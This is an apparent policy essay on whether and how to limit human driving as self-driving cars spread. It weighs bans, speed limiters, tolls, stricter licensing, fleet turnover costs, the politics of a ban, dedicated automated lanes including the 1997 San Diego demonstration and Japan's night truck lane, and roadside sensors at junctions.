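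Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, looks for a right to drive that is distinct from a general right to be left alone. He tries to derive it from freedom of movement, but this fails because a passenger moves as freely as a driver. He finds a better basis for the right in its consequences. *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is a duty to buy and use a self-driving car. They need extraordinary evidence, because such a duty makes everyone who doesn't do so a wrongdoer. A ban on driving would demand slightly less than this duty, because people could take the bus instead, but it would demand the same where there is no bus.

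Many people like driving. Bhargava and Berkey consider giving up that pleasure a modest sacrifice, and point out that nobody excuses drunk driving because drinking is fun. Enthusiasts could still drive on racetracks and private roads. Müller and Gogoll would likewise ban human drivers only from regular traffic, and end with a proposal to reconcile the ban with people's enjoyment of driving.

A racetrack would not replace everything that people value in driving, though. Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, describe the road as one of the few places where people of every age, class and temperament still have to deal with each other as equals. They still favour a ban, but treat these losses as reasons to introduce it gradually. That seems fair. The losses are real, but it is hard to justify a fatal crash to a bereaved family on the grounds that the other driver enjoyed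 driving.

### Poorer and rural drivers

A ban would hurt some people far more than others. A wealthy commuter might replace a car a few years early, while someone with a ten-year-old car and no savings might lose the only way to get to work. The Engineering Ethics Blog (2019) described a proposal to reserve lanes for driverless cars, close some areas to human drivers and eventually speed up the switch by law, and noted that the plan had "aspects of class".

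Bhargava and Berkey's principle forbids a person to drive only if the alternative would cost that person at most modestly more. A fare 25 percent higher than the cost of driving might be a modest increase for a rich person but not for a poor one. The principle works as ethics, but it would be hard to enforce as law because police cannot check a driver's finances at the roadside. Legislators would have to use a cruder test, such as the age of the car, or pay people to switch.

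Rural drivers can't get a driverless taxi at any price. A reader of The Argument, an American online magazine, gives the example of a January trip from Grand Rapids, Michigan, to a university campus in Big Rapids, a small town to the north. About 40 percent of American road deaths happen in rural areas. A ban limited to cities with good taxi services would be the fairest kind, but it would leave out many of the most dangerous roads.

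### Surveillance and dependence on a few companies

A driverless taxi records where its passengers go, and its owner can refuse to take them. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, asks what people could do if Google, whose parent company owns Waymo, refused to drive them to a shooting range or insisted on an "eco-friendly" route. According to Jordan's *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars*, the writer Matthew Crawford worries that technology firms will use passengers' data to profile them, steer their behaviour and sell them things.

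The usual reply is that a right to drive would do little for privacy. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that phones, bank cards and toll tags already reveal where people go, and recommends a law requiring the government to show probable cause before tracking anyone's location. The Texas Public Policy Foundation itself cites figures that support this reply. They show that 84 percent of major car brands share or sell customers' data and 92 percent give customers no control over it, and nearly all the cars those brands sell have human drivers.

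The reply is less convincing about refusal of service. Governments could require the operators to accept any paying passenger, as common carriers such as railways must. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving would go further and rule out central control of all vehicles unless it could exclude total surveillance and tampering.

The most serious practical objection to banning human driving is that people would depend on self-driving cars, and recent events have strengthened this objection. When Waymo took its cars off the freeways in November 2026, passengers could still travel by freeway because other people could drive them. If human driving had been illegal and Waymo the main operator, a fault in one company's software could have emptied the freeways. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, stalled Waymos blocked junctions. The German commission also feared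 that people would lose the skill to take over, which nobody can restore at short notice.

Competition would reduce the danger if the companies did not share the same software or weaknesses. A government could also keep a reserve of trained drivers and cars with steering wheels. Both precautions cost money, and people who argue for limiting human driving because it would save lives usually leave out that cost.

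### Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks

Governments can make human driving less dangerous without banning it. Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have intelligent speed assistance. The system gets the speed limit from a camera that reads signs, a digital map or both. If the driver goes too fast, it sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back on the accelerator or reduces power. The driver can override it by pressing harder or switch it off for the journey, so it advises the driver more than it limits speed.

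Even so, it can change how people drive. In a trial on New York City's municipal vehicles, similar equipment cut the time drivers spent more than 11 miles an hour over the limit by 64 percent, though city employees in city vehicles may be more compliant than other drivers. European safety campaigners have forecast a 20 percent fall in deaths if all cars had the system, but drivers who find the warnings annoying can turn them off, so the real effect could be much smaller.

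Some American states have begun to require stricter devices in the cars of the worst speeding offenders. A Virginia law passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026 lets courts order speed limiters for drivers convicted of serious speeding. Washington State passed a similar law in 2025 that takes effect in 2029.

An alcohol interlock prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, and requires further tests during the journey. American courts and licensing authorities have ordered them for convicted drunk drivers for decades. Repeat offences fall by about two-thirds while the device is in the car, but rise again once it is removed. The EU requires new cars to have a connection for an interlock, though not the interlock itself. In 2021 the US Congress told the federal road safety regulator to require all new cars to have technology that detects drunk drivers, but the regulator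 missed its November 2024 deadline.

IIHS has estimated that alcohol detection systems in every car could prevent more than a quarter of American road deaths. If this estimate and the European forecast for speed assistance are both right, and the two measures work independently, together they would prevent 1 − 0.75 × 0.80, or 40 percent, of deaths. The true figure would be lower because drunk drivers often speed, but it would still be a large part of what self-driving cars might achieve, and people could continue to drive.

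Voters tolerate tens of thousands of road deaths and have not demanded limiters. Sparrow and Howard suggest this is because a limiter takes something away from the driver, while a self-driving car relieves people of a chore. They conclude that the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse to use self-driving cars than for people who refuse limiters. They may underestimate how many drivers don't regard driving as a chore.

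### Tolls and zones

A city could also charge human drivers to enter certain streets and let self-driving cars in free. Cameras would read number plates, and the city would bill the owner of any vehicle not on an exempt list, as already happens with congestion charges. New York has charged most cars $9 to enter lower Manhattan at busy times since January 2025, and about a tenth fewer vehicles now enter. Such charges clearly reduce driving, but nobody has good evidence on how exempting self-driving cars would affect crashes.

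The charge could reflect the risk that driving imposes on others. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million. At 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, deaths cost about 16 cents a mile. If self-driving cars would prevent 80 percent of those deaths, and half of the victims were people outside the driver's own car, the charge would be about 6.5 cents a mile. The average American car covers roughly 11,400 miles a year, so its owner would pay around $740. Including injuries would raise the charge. Both percentages are guesses, but a fair charge would probably discourage some driving without ending it.

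An exemption could also backfire, because empty self-driving cars would enter free and add to congestion. In LEVITATE's simulations of European cities, high parking charges led such cars to circle the streets, and crash rates rose for a time. A city that wanted fewer crashes would do better to charge empty cars too. A flat charge would also burden poorer drivers most, unless the city gave them discounts or spent the money on buses.

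### Market Street

Downtown Market Street in San Francisco is a small example of a street that excludes ordinary drivers but admits self-driving cars. In January 2020 the city closed it to private cars but kept it open to buses, streetcars, taxis, delivery vehicles and bicycles. In April 2025 Mayor Daniel Lurie announced that Waymo could use the street, hoping to bring people back to a downtown that had lost many of its shoppers and office workers. Waymo began picking up passengers there that August, at set places and outside the busiest hours.

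The city let in Uber's and Lyft's premium cars at the same time, and these have human drivers, so it had not decided that self-driving cars were safer than people. It distinguished between private cars and commercial services, and the self-driving cars still shared the street with cyclists, pedestrians and professional drivers. Cycling and public transport advocates objected that more cars would slow the buses and defeat the purpose of the closure.

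Market Street shows that a city can exclude most human drivers from a busy street and keep the rule for years, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. The pandemic emptied downtown within weeks of the closure, so simply comparing crashes before and after would be misleading, and Waymo's cars were already driving on ordinary streets nearby. The city closed the street to help buses and cyclists, and letting robotaxis in made the closure more controversial.

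### Stricter licensing

Stricter licensing would remove only the most dangerous drivers. According to Sparrow and Howard, a small percentage of drivers, mainly the young and the reckless, cause most deaths on the road. If so, taking away their licences could save many lives.

Courts often hesitate to take away a dangerous driver's licence. As The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* explains, a judge may let a repeat drunk driver keep a licence because that person has no other way to get to work, buy food or look after children. Families and officials are similarly reluctant to stop an elderly person from driving when that person is no longer fit to drive. Cheap driverless taxis would make it much less cruel to take away a licence in both cases. Authorities could then set higher standards for everyone, with regular retests and quicker suspensions.

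Many American states bar beginners from driving at night or with teenage passengers, and the stronger versions of these rules have cut fatal crashes among 16-year-olds by roughly a fifth or more. Suspending licences works less well, because many people who lose theirs drive anyway. An affordable alternative to driving would remove one of their reasons, and an interlock or limiter could stop some of those who would still drive.

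Taking licences away from the drivers who endanger others most is probably the best of the limits on human driving. The moral argument for limits is most persuasive for these drivers, and the policy doesn't need a new legal principle. But it depends on taxis that most of the country does not have.

### How long it would take to replace the cars

Human-driven cars would stay on the road for many years after a government banned their sale. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new vehicle replaced an old one, replacing the whole fleet would take about 18 years. Elon Musk guessed in 2015 that the switch to self-driving cars might take about 20 years, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015).

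The 18-year figure depends on owners always scrapping the oldest cars first. In practice, some cars crash while they are still new and others last for decades. At the other extreme, if every car had the same chance of being scrapped in any year, regardless of age, 37 percent of the human-driven cars would remain after 18 years and 10 percent after 42. The actual rate of replacement is between these two extremes, and it has been slowing because people keep their cars longer. The average American car was 11.4 years old when Sparrow and Howard wrote, and about 12.8 in 2025.

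Self-driving taxis could shorten the wait, because each might replace about two private cars. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and its fleet had about 4,000 vehicles by October, so each car averages at least 50,000 miles a year, more than four times as many as the average American car. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, which reduces the advantage to roughly two to one. It would shrink further at rush hour, when many people want cars at once.

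A government could replace the fleet faster by buying back old cars. To finish in nine years instead of 18, it would have to retire an extra 16 million cars a year, or about 145 million in all. At $10,000 each, they would cost $1.45 trillion. Cash for Clunkers, the largest American scheme of this kind, retired about 680,000 cars in 2009 for just under $3 billion. The faster timetable would need about 24 such schemes every year. Car factories would also have to double their output for nine years and then cut it again.

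It might still be worth the money. Defant gives an early official estimate of 36,640 American road deaths in 2025. If self-driving cars prevented 80 percent of them, avoidable deaths would start at about 29,300 a year. If these deaths then fell in proportion to the number of human-driven cars, the 18-year timetable would allow as many as nine years with the full fleet, and the nine-year timetable half that number. The faster timetable would therefore save about 132,000 lives at roughly $11 million each, somewhat less than the $13.7 million the government is prepared to spend to prevent a death.

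That result depends heavily on two guesses. Nobody has yet shown that self-driving cars would prevent 80 percent of deaths, and the price of $10,000 per car might be too low or too high. The calculation also assumes that humans drive every car at the start, although many cars would already be self-driving by the time a government banned the rest. The average new car in the United States costs about $50,000, so $10,000 would not buy a replacement, and many sellers would need cheap taxi rides or a much larger subsidy. Buying 145 million new cars at that price would cost over $7 trillion.

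Sparrow and Howard find it hard to imagine a government winning support for an outright ban on human driving. They think a government is more likely to require that new cars have self-driving systems and no manual controls. It might instead prohibit people from manually driving cars that can drive themselves. Mixed traffic would continue for many years under either rule.

### The politics of a ban

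Voters show no sign of wanting limits on human driving. In a 2016 University of Michigan survey, about 95 percent of American drivers wanted a fully self-driving car to have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls. In Gallup's October 2025 poll, James found that only 19 percent of respondents would own or lease a driverless car, the same share as in 2018. The share who expected such cars to be common within five years had risen from 19 to 31 percent.

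In a September 2025 poll by The Argument, 41 percent of Americans said their own city or town should ban self-driving cars, while 28 percent said it should allow them. *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that unions had blocked bills favourable to the developers in at least eight states by May 2026. In February 2026, Iowa lawmakers advanced bills to restrict commercial self-driving vehicles (Hanson, 2026, *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills*). A Colorado measure would require a licensed human in every self-driving commercial vehicle, with fines that double for each repeat offence (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*).

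Defenders of human driving have prepared for a ban. The R Street Institute reports that Charles C. W. Cooke, an editor at the conservative National Review Online, called for a constitutional amendment to protect the right to drive. UnHerd's *Could we drag drivers from their cars?* (2019) compares the coming fight over driving to the one over gun control, and describes a Human Driving Association with 10,000 members whose founder also wanted a constitutional right to drive. In The Drive's *We Need An NRA-Type Lobby for Human Driving*, an enthusiast expects that the best case, short of a ban, is decades of mixed traffic with tracking devices, per-mile tolls and automatic fines.

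In Texas, the Republican legislator Matt Schaefer twice proposed adding a right to human driving to the state constitution, first in 2021 (Schaefer, in *H.J.R. No. 98*) and again in 2023. The second version would have recognised a right to travel in a vehicle "using human decision-making" (Schaefer, in *H.J.R. No. 106*). It went to the transportation committee that March and did not advance further (Schaefer, 2023, in *TX HJR106*). Both versions allowed laws on licences and on drivers' mental and physical fitness, so either would have permitted much stricter licensing.

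California's proposed Drive My Car Act would instead limit economic pressure on people to give up driving. The bill, introduced in February 2026, would stop insurers from charging people more for leaving a self-driving system switched off, or from requiring them to use it as a condition of cover (BillTrack50 (2026)). Each violation could cost an insurer up to $10,000. The bill would block one of the ways Sparrow and Howard expected human driving to decline. It would also spread the cost of crashes over everyone who buys insurance, so people who used the safer system would help pay for the crashes of those who chose not to.

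Fear of a ban on human driving may do more harm than any ban is likely to do good. The Texas Public Policy Foundation says it does not oppose self-driving vehicles, but it wants states to guarantee the right to drive. One of its reasons is a study that found self-driving cars would reduce congestion only if every car were automated. The foundation expects someone to use such findings to justify a ban.

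According to The Argument, this fear explains part of the resistance to Waymo, and governments can easily answer it. They can allow self-driving cars without making them compulsory, and let safe drivers keep their own cars. The moral case for a ban does not refute this position, because it depends on conditions about the price and availability of self-driving cars that are unmet almost everywhere. For now, people who say that self-driving cars can succeed only once human drivers are off the road give those drivers a reason to oppose the cars.

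## Separate lanes and roads for self-driving cars

A government could keep human drivers out of one lane without banning them from the whole road. A dedicated lane is one that the road authority reserves for self-driving vehicles, either at all times or at set hours. It may be separated from other traffic by concrete barriers or only by paint and overhead signs. A separate road or guideway has no human drivers in any lane.

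Separation helps most with the crashes that a self-driving car can do least to prevent, especially rear-end crashes caused by human drivers. In a dedicated lane, the vehicle behind is also self-driving and keeps its distance. A barrier also stops human drivers from cutting in. A separate road can also eliminate crossing traffic by using bridges instead of junctions, although motorways already have no crossing traffic.

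The lane next to the median is usually the cheapest to convert, but vehicles have to cross the ordinary lanes to enter and leave it. Merging is already difficult for automated vehicles. Gray (2019), in *Road upgrades to help humans drive alongside automated cars*, quotes Martin Dirnwöber, who coordinated the European project INFRAMIX, as warning that they may stop at an on-ramp to wait for a gap, causing a jam. A vehicle that breaks down in a single walled lane traps everyone behind it. Most trips also start and end on ordinary streets, where the car must cope with human drivers or a person must take over.

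Most road deaths also happen away from motorways. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), urban Interstates carried nearly 15 percent of American traffic but had only 5 percent of fatal crashes. Early studies for that programme estimated that automation would cut crashes on these roads by 26 to 85 percent. If fatal crashes fell by the same proportions, automating every urban Interstate would prevent 1.3 to 4.3 percent of the country's fatal crashes. The gain would be larger if the new lanes drew traffic away from more dangerous roads.

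### The automated highway programme

Engineers worked on special roads for self-driving cars long before they could build a car that drove itself on ordinary roads. General Motors exhibited the idea at the 1939 World's Fair in New York. In the late 1950s it worked with the electronics company RCA on cars that steered along a cable under the road surface. In the 1960s a British government laboratory drove a Citroën this way at 80 miles an hour.

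In 1991 Congress told the US Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and to have a road or test track running by 1997. The department went further, planning to choose a single design for the country and test a prototype by 2002. In 1994 it gave the work to a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Lockheed Martin, California's transport department and the University of California's PATH research programme. The department planned to spend about $20 million a year for seven years and required the members to pay at least a fifth of the total cost.

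The consortium met the 1997 deadline with a public demonstration near San Diego from 7 to 10 August. It used 7.6 miles (12 km) of carpool lanes on Interstate 15, separated from other traffic by concrete barriers. In *The Dream of an Automated Highway*, an article for the Federal Highway Administration, Ferlis (2007) says that more than 20 automated vehicles "operated flawlessly" for four days.

Some of them steered by magnets in the road. *What If Cars Could Drive Themselves?* (Shladover, 2000), by PATH's deputy director, explains the method. Workers buried cheap magnets every four feet along the middle of the lane, and sensors under the bumpers measured the car's position to within a centimetre. Each magnet had either its north or its south pole facing up, so a row of them could encode the curves and slopes ahead in binary. Radar or a laser measured the distance to the vehicle in front,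 and the cars shared information by radio. A single 166 MHz Pentium computer in each car handled all of this.

Eight of the cars drove as a platoon, 6.5 metres apart at about 105 km/h. Driving this close together could let an automated lane carry more traffic. If each car is 5 metres long and the next platoon follows 60 metres behind, eight cars take up 40 + 45.5 + 60 = 145.5 metres of road, or about 18 metres each. At that speed, the lane would carry nearly 5,800 cars an hour, compared with about 2,200 in a lane of human drivers.

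### The dispute over dedicated lanes

The consortium never settled whether automated vehicles needed lanes of their own. At San Diego, Carnegie Mellon University showed a car and buses that relied on their own sensors, an approach that could in principle work in mixed traffic. The consortium's traffic models favoured dedicated lanes:

| Arrangement | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2,200 |
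| Automated vehicles driving singly in a dedicated lane | 1,500–5,000 |
| Automated platoons in a dedicated lane | 2,300–11,000 |

In the models, automated vehicles added little capacity in mixed traffic. The models were preliminary and left out trucks and all ramps between the road's start and end. A dedicated lane did not guarantee a gain either, since the lowest capacity figure for single automated vehicles was below the one for human drivers.

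At most traffic levels, platoons had more collisions than automated vehicles that communicated but kept further apart. They had fewer high-speed collisions, because cars in a platoon are so close together that they hit each other before their speeds differ by much. Platoons were safest overall only when a lane carried more than 3,500 vehicles an hour.

State and local transport officials doubted that they could pay for lanes reserved for automated vehicles, or defend them politically. The Federal Highway Administration's *An Hypothesized Evolution of an Automated Highway System* (1996) had already questioned the common assumption that such lanes were necessary. The consortium therefore kept the mixed-traffic option open, even though its own analysis had found little benefit in it. *Vision of Automated Highways*, from the world road association PIARC, describes a compromise in which automated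 vehicles first gather in lanes that ordinary vehicles can also use, and get dedicated lanes only once the technology is proven.

Supporters and officials also had different costs in mind. Government Technology's *Where the Research Meets the Road* reports that Dick Bishop, the programme's federal manager, claimed equipping a mile of highway would cost less than $10,000, while building a new mile cost between $1 million and $100 million. The consortium hoped to get the equipment in each car down to about $1,000. But Bishop's lower figure covers only the technology. The consortium estimated that a dedicated lane would cost about as much to build as a carpool lane, and it would need its own ramps. At the time, widening a federally funded road cost more than $1 million a mile on average, and rebuilding one urban interchange could cost tens of millions. Spending $10,000 a mile would be enough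 only if the authority took an existing lane away from other traffic.

### Why the programme ended

The Department of Transportation began to lose interest before the demonstration. By early 1997 it preferred technology that could reach drivers sooner, such as collision warnings. That December it announced it would withdraw its funding, and the consortium's work stopped the following spring. California PATH's *National Automated Highway System Consortium Reports Posted Online* (2007) attributes the end of the work to the loss of federal funding and says most of the technical reports remained unpublished for a decade.

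The department had asked a committee of the Transportation Research Board to review the programme, and the committee agreed with the decision to end it. It thought the legal, social and technical questions were too hard for anyone to choose a national design in seven years. The department had told the consortium both to evaluate automated highways and to promote them, and the committee found signs of bias as a result. For example, the consortium reported that a workshop of land-use experts had expected minimal effects on development, but the workshop's draft report contained no such conclusion. The consortium's decisions also required consensus among its members, which made it hard to change course.

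In 2000, Shladover still thought that vehicles could be driving themselves in protected lanes within a decade, and that the largest obstacle might be a false impression of how difficult and expensive this would be. He was right that the basic technology worked, but he said less about who would pay for the lanes. Ferlis points out that a new lane stands nearly empty until enough people own suitable cars, and that converting an existing lane makes congestion worse for everyone else. He also predicted that better computer vision could one day make separate lanes unnecessary, which is roughly what has happened on the city streets where Waymo operates.

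### What happens to the other lanes

Suppose 6,000 vehicles an hour use a three-lane motorway where each lane can carry 2,200 an hour. Traffic is heavy but moving. If 5 percent of the vehicles are self-driving and the authority gives them one lane, 300 vehicles an hour have that lane to themselves. The other 5,700 have to fit into two lanes with room for 4,400, so a queue forms and grows by 1,300 vehicles every hour.

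The table shows how many vehicles the road can carry before the ordinary lanes jam. Without a dedicated lane, the limit is 6,600 an hour.

| Share of self-driving vehicles | Limit with one lane reserved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,630 | −30% |
| 20% | 5,500 | −17% |
| 33% | 6,600 | none |
| 50% | 8,800 | +33% |

The last row requires self-driving vehicles to use their lane twice as densely as human drivers would. The break-even share does not depend on how closely those vehicles follow one another. On a road with *n* lanes, reserving one leaves human drivers with (*n* − 1)/*n* of the road, so the reservation is worthwhile only when they make up less than that share of the traffic. The self-driving share must therefore exceed 1/*n*, which is a half on a two-lane carriageway, a third on three lanes and a quarter on four. Simulations published in 2017 by Alireza Talebpour and two colleagues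 gave similar thresholds of 50 percent for two lanes and 30 percent for four.

The threshold is slightly higher if self-driving vehicles already improve the flow of mixed traffic. On three lanes, it rises from 33 to about 35 percent with the 7.5 percent gain in capacity that Kumar and colleagues estimated for fully automated traffic. No country is near these figures.

The authority could avoid the problem by reserving the lane only when enough self-driving vehicles are on the road. INFRAMIX simulated this approach and prepared trials on 20-kilometre stretches of motorway in Austria and Spain. Roadside equipment would count the automated vehicles and direct them into one lane, while overhead signs told human drivers to keep out. Building an extra lane would also spare the other drivers, but in the example above it would carry 300 vehicles an hour despite having room for at least 2,200.

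### Who objects to losing a lane

Drivers have fought such changes before. In 1976 California reserved one lane in each direction of the Santa Monica Freeway in Los Angeles for buses and carpools. Traffic jams and crashes increased, the public was furious, and a federal judge stopped the experiment after 21 weeks. Anyone could have used those lanes by sharing a car, but to use a lane for self-driving cars, people would have to buy a new vehicle or pay for a taxi.

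The Transportation Research Board's committee asked whether dedicated lanes would be politically feasible if many motorists could not afford automated vehicles. Environmentalists and planners who spoke to the consortium feared that faster commuting would encourage people to live further from cities, which could increase total driving and emissions. They also expected extra traffic from the automated lanes to pour onto the streets around each exit.

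Bus passengers have a strong objection if the authority takes over a carpool or bus lane, as the San Diego demonstration did for a few days. At 1.5 people each, the 300 self-driving cars in the example would carry about 450 people an hour, while one bus a minute with 40 passengers would carry 2,400 an hour.

### A night lane for trucks in Japan

Japan has avoided much of this conflict by reserving a motorway lane when few people need it. In March 2023 its economy ministry published a plan to give self-driving trucks a lane of the Shin-Tomei Expressway overnight (Jen, 2024, *Dedicated self driving truck lane to open in Japan*). The lane opened in March 2025 and runs for about 100 kilometres between Numazu and Hamamatsu, southwest of Tokyo. It operates on weekdays from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Self-driving trucks have priority in the lane but not exclusive use of it.

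The software company Tier IV completed test runs in the lane that spring (Awan, 2025, *Tier IV successfully tests autonomous trucks on highway priority lanes*). Japan's main truck makers have also tested Level 4 trucks on the expressway in a project sponsored by two ministries (Just Auto, *Japanese truck makers launch L4 autonomous trials*). But regular driverless service is still some way off. Transport Journal reports that in February 2026 a tractor-trailer using Tier IV's technology drove between Tokyo and Osaka at Level 2+, which still requires a human driver. The truck made two round trips on a route of about 500 kilometres and used automated driving for about 100 kilometres of it (Logistics Manager, *Autonomous trucking trial completed in Japan*). These trials measured factors such as lane-keeping and trailer sway, which provide little evidence of whether the lane prevents crashes.

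Japan's main motive for separate lanes is a shortage of drivers, which may leave as much as a quarter of its current freight undelivered by 2030, according to News On Japan's *Isuzu Begins Full Development of Second-Generation AI Truck*. Isuzu wants to introduce Level 4 trucks in fiscal 2027. Separate lanes can make sense as a response to the shortage even if they do little for safety, because truck drivers spend most of their time on long motorway journeys.

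Self-driving trucks still need human drivers for the first and last mile. The trucking company T2 plans to run its trucks autonomously on the motorway and use human drivers between the interchanges and its customers' warehouses. Washinmura's *T2 Achieves Japan's First Automated Toll Gate Passage by Autonomous Truck* (2026) describes the hubs where those drivers would get on and off. T2 also had to develop a way for its trucks to pass through toll gates, which they can't avoid even with their own lane.

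MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, has a more ambitious plan called Autoflow Road. Unmanned vehicles would carry pallets between Tokyo and Osaka in a space closed to other traffic. The ministry hopes to open the first sections by 2030, possibly on parts of the Shin-Tomei Expressway that are still under construction. It expects the system to cover 8 to 22 percent of the future shortfall in freight capacity.

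### How people drive near automated trucks

A lane for trucks also affects the people driving beside it. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 63 drivers in a simulator at the University of New South Wales. The volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a 12.7-kilometre, three-lane motorway with three busy 1.5-kilometre stretches where vehicles joined and left.

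The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four layouts. One had no dedicated lane. In the other three, the lane furthest from the ramps became a dedicated lane on the busy stretches. The dedicated lane was longer than the busy stretch in one layout, the same length in another and shorter in the third. Every volunteer was to drive four times, in random order, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the other traffic. The trucks were 15 metres long and travelled in groups of two or three.

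The main safety measure was how much of their following time people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

| Share of automated trucks | Following time at gaps under 1.5 s | Following time spent behind a truck |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.5% | 8% |
| 40% | 26.8% | 16% |
| 60% | 24.7% | 26% |
| 80% | 18.1% | 48% |

People left longer gaps when there were more trucks, mainly because they were more often behind one. When following a car, they spent 28 percent of the time at gaps under 1.5 seconds, compared with 13 percent when following a truck. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to people following trucks more often, but their figures support only a little over half of it. If those two percentages had stayed the same throughout, the time at short gaps would have fallen by about six percentage points, but it fell by ten. The rest of the drop may be chance, because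 the researchers found no clear change in how people followed either kind of vehicle.

The layout of the dedicated lane made no detectable difference to safety or travel time:

| Dedicated lane | Drivers | Near-collisions per 100 km (95% interval) | Seconds per busy stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 m | 16 | 1.5 (0.7–3.3) | 58.0 |
| 1,500 m | 17 | 4.9 (2.7–9.0) | 57.8 |
| 1,200 m | 15 | 4.0 (2.1–7.6) | 59.4 |
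| None | 15 | 3.2 (1.7–6.1) | 58.6 |

A near-collision here means the driver was within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. There were 113, and the simulator recorded contact in 44 percent. The longest lane had the lowest rate, perhaps because the trucks could enter and leave it away from the ramps, but the differences between layouts could be due to chance. The researchers had calculated that they needed 116 volunteers to compare the layouts properly, so they could have detected only a large effect. The travel time result is firmer because it rules out a difference of more than about five seconds per stretch.

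The finding about trucks may not hold on real roads, where studies have found that people follow vans and trucks more closely than cars. Headsets make distances look shorter than they are, which could explain the longer gaps behind large trucks. Every truck in the simulation was automated, so the effect may come from their size rather than automation. The volunteers were mostly young students. The number of near-collisions also did not fall as the share of trucks rose.

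If the effect is real, it counts slightly against a dedicated lane. People left more room because they were behind trucks, and moving the trucks out of ordinary traffic would remove that benefit.

### Other reserved roads

Several other projects described as roads for self-driving cars separate them only partly, or on a very small scale. In 2020 Michigan announced a plan for special lanes along about 40 miles of the Interstate 94 corridor between Detroit and Ann Arbor. The pilot that opened in 2024 covers three miles. Any driver can use the lane, which has cameras and other sensors beside it, so the pilot tests roadside equipment more than separation.

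China's expressway from Beijing to the new city of Xiong'an is about 100 kilometres long and opened in full at the end of 2023. Its planners intended the inner lanes for automated driving. Such a plan takes nothing from human drivers until the authorities exclude them from those lanes, which is also when the capacity problem begins.

The first residents moved into Toyota's Woven City, a private test town near Mount Fuji, in September 2025. Toyota designed separate streets for automated vehicles, for pedestrians, and for a mix of pedestrians and slow personal vehicles. It could do this because it owned the site, a former car factory, and had no existing traffic to displace. Toyota plans for about 2,000 residents, so the town can show how such streets work but not how an existing city could pay for them.

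Human drivers can't hit driverless vehicles that run on purpose-built tracks, but these vehicles can take passengers only where the track goes. Small driverless cars have carried students around Morgantown, West Virginia, on their own concrete track since 1975. At London's Heathrow Airport, 21 four-seat pods began running between a car park and Terminal 5 in 2011. The track, vehicles and stations cost about £30 million, or roughly £8 million for each of the track's 3.8 kilometres.

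## Roadside sensors and radio links

Roadside sensors and radios could help self-driving cars without reserving lanes for them or taking away anyone's licence. A camera on a pole can see round corners where a car can't, and a radio can send the car what the camera detects. Human drivers need no new equipment, because the sensors detect their cars just as they detect pedestrians and cyclists.

A roadside unit can tell an equipped car about every vehicle in view, including those without radios, which is a big advantage in mixed traffic. Cars can also broadcast their positions to each other, but that works only if both have radios. If a tenth of all cars had them, only about one pair in a hundred could exchange messages.

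### A red-light runner behind a building

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a green light at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A human driver is coming from the right at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and is about to run the red light. If neither brakes, both cars will reach the crossing point at the same moment. Between them is a building whose corner is 8 metres from the self-driving car's path and 10 metres from the other car's path.

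The self-driving car's own sensors have a clear view of the other car only once 8/*y* + 10/*x* ≥ 1, where *x* is the self-driving car's distance from the crossing point and *y* is the other car's. At *t* seconds before the crossing, *x* = 15*t* and *y* = 20*t*. The sensors therefore first have a clear view at *t* = 10/15 + 8/20 ≈ 1.07 seconds, when the self-driving car is 16 metres from the crossing point.

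A camera and radar at the junction have been tracking the other car for some time, but the software still has to predict whether its driver will stop. A driver at 20 m/s who is *s* metres from the stop line needs to brake at 400/(2*s*) m/s² to stop in time. If the software raises the alarm when this figure passes 4 m/s², the car is 50 metres from the line. With the line 10 metres short of the crossing point, the alarm comes 3.0 seconds before the cars would meet.

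The roadside unit then broadcasts the other car's position, speed and direction. The self-driving car checks the message's digital signature and time stamp, places the other car on its own map, moves that position forward to make up for the delay, and brakes.

Most of the delays in the table below come from field tests. Yang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments*, put 14 sensor units around a roundabout and timed nearly 840,000 messages. Processing took 52 milliseconds on average, and sending the result to a central computer over a commercial 5G network took 28. On a campus in Tokyo, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, measured 42 milliseconds for a decision and about 100 for the vehicle to respond. The 10 milliseconds for checking the message is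 a guess. The car's own sensors also need about 200 milliseconds to confirm a new object over three successive frames, but the roadside unit has already confirmed it long before the alarm.

| Step | Own sensors (ms) | Roadside unit (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Process the sensor data | 52 | 52 |
| Confirm the object | 200 | already done |
| Send the message | none | 28 |
| Check the message | none | 10 |
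| Decide | 42 | 42 |
| Brakes respond | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 394 | 232 |

With only its own sensors, the self-driving car starts braking 0.67 seconds before the crossing, when it has 10 metres left. Even if it brakes at 8 m/s², it reaches the other car's path at about 29 km/h and probably hits the back of that car. With the roadside message, it starts braking 2.1 seconds earlier, 2.77 seconds before the crossing. It then has about 41 metres and can stop by braking at 2.7 m/s², a third as hard. Gentler braking also gives a human driver behind more time to react, so an early warning could prevent some rear-end crashes.

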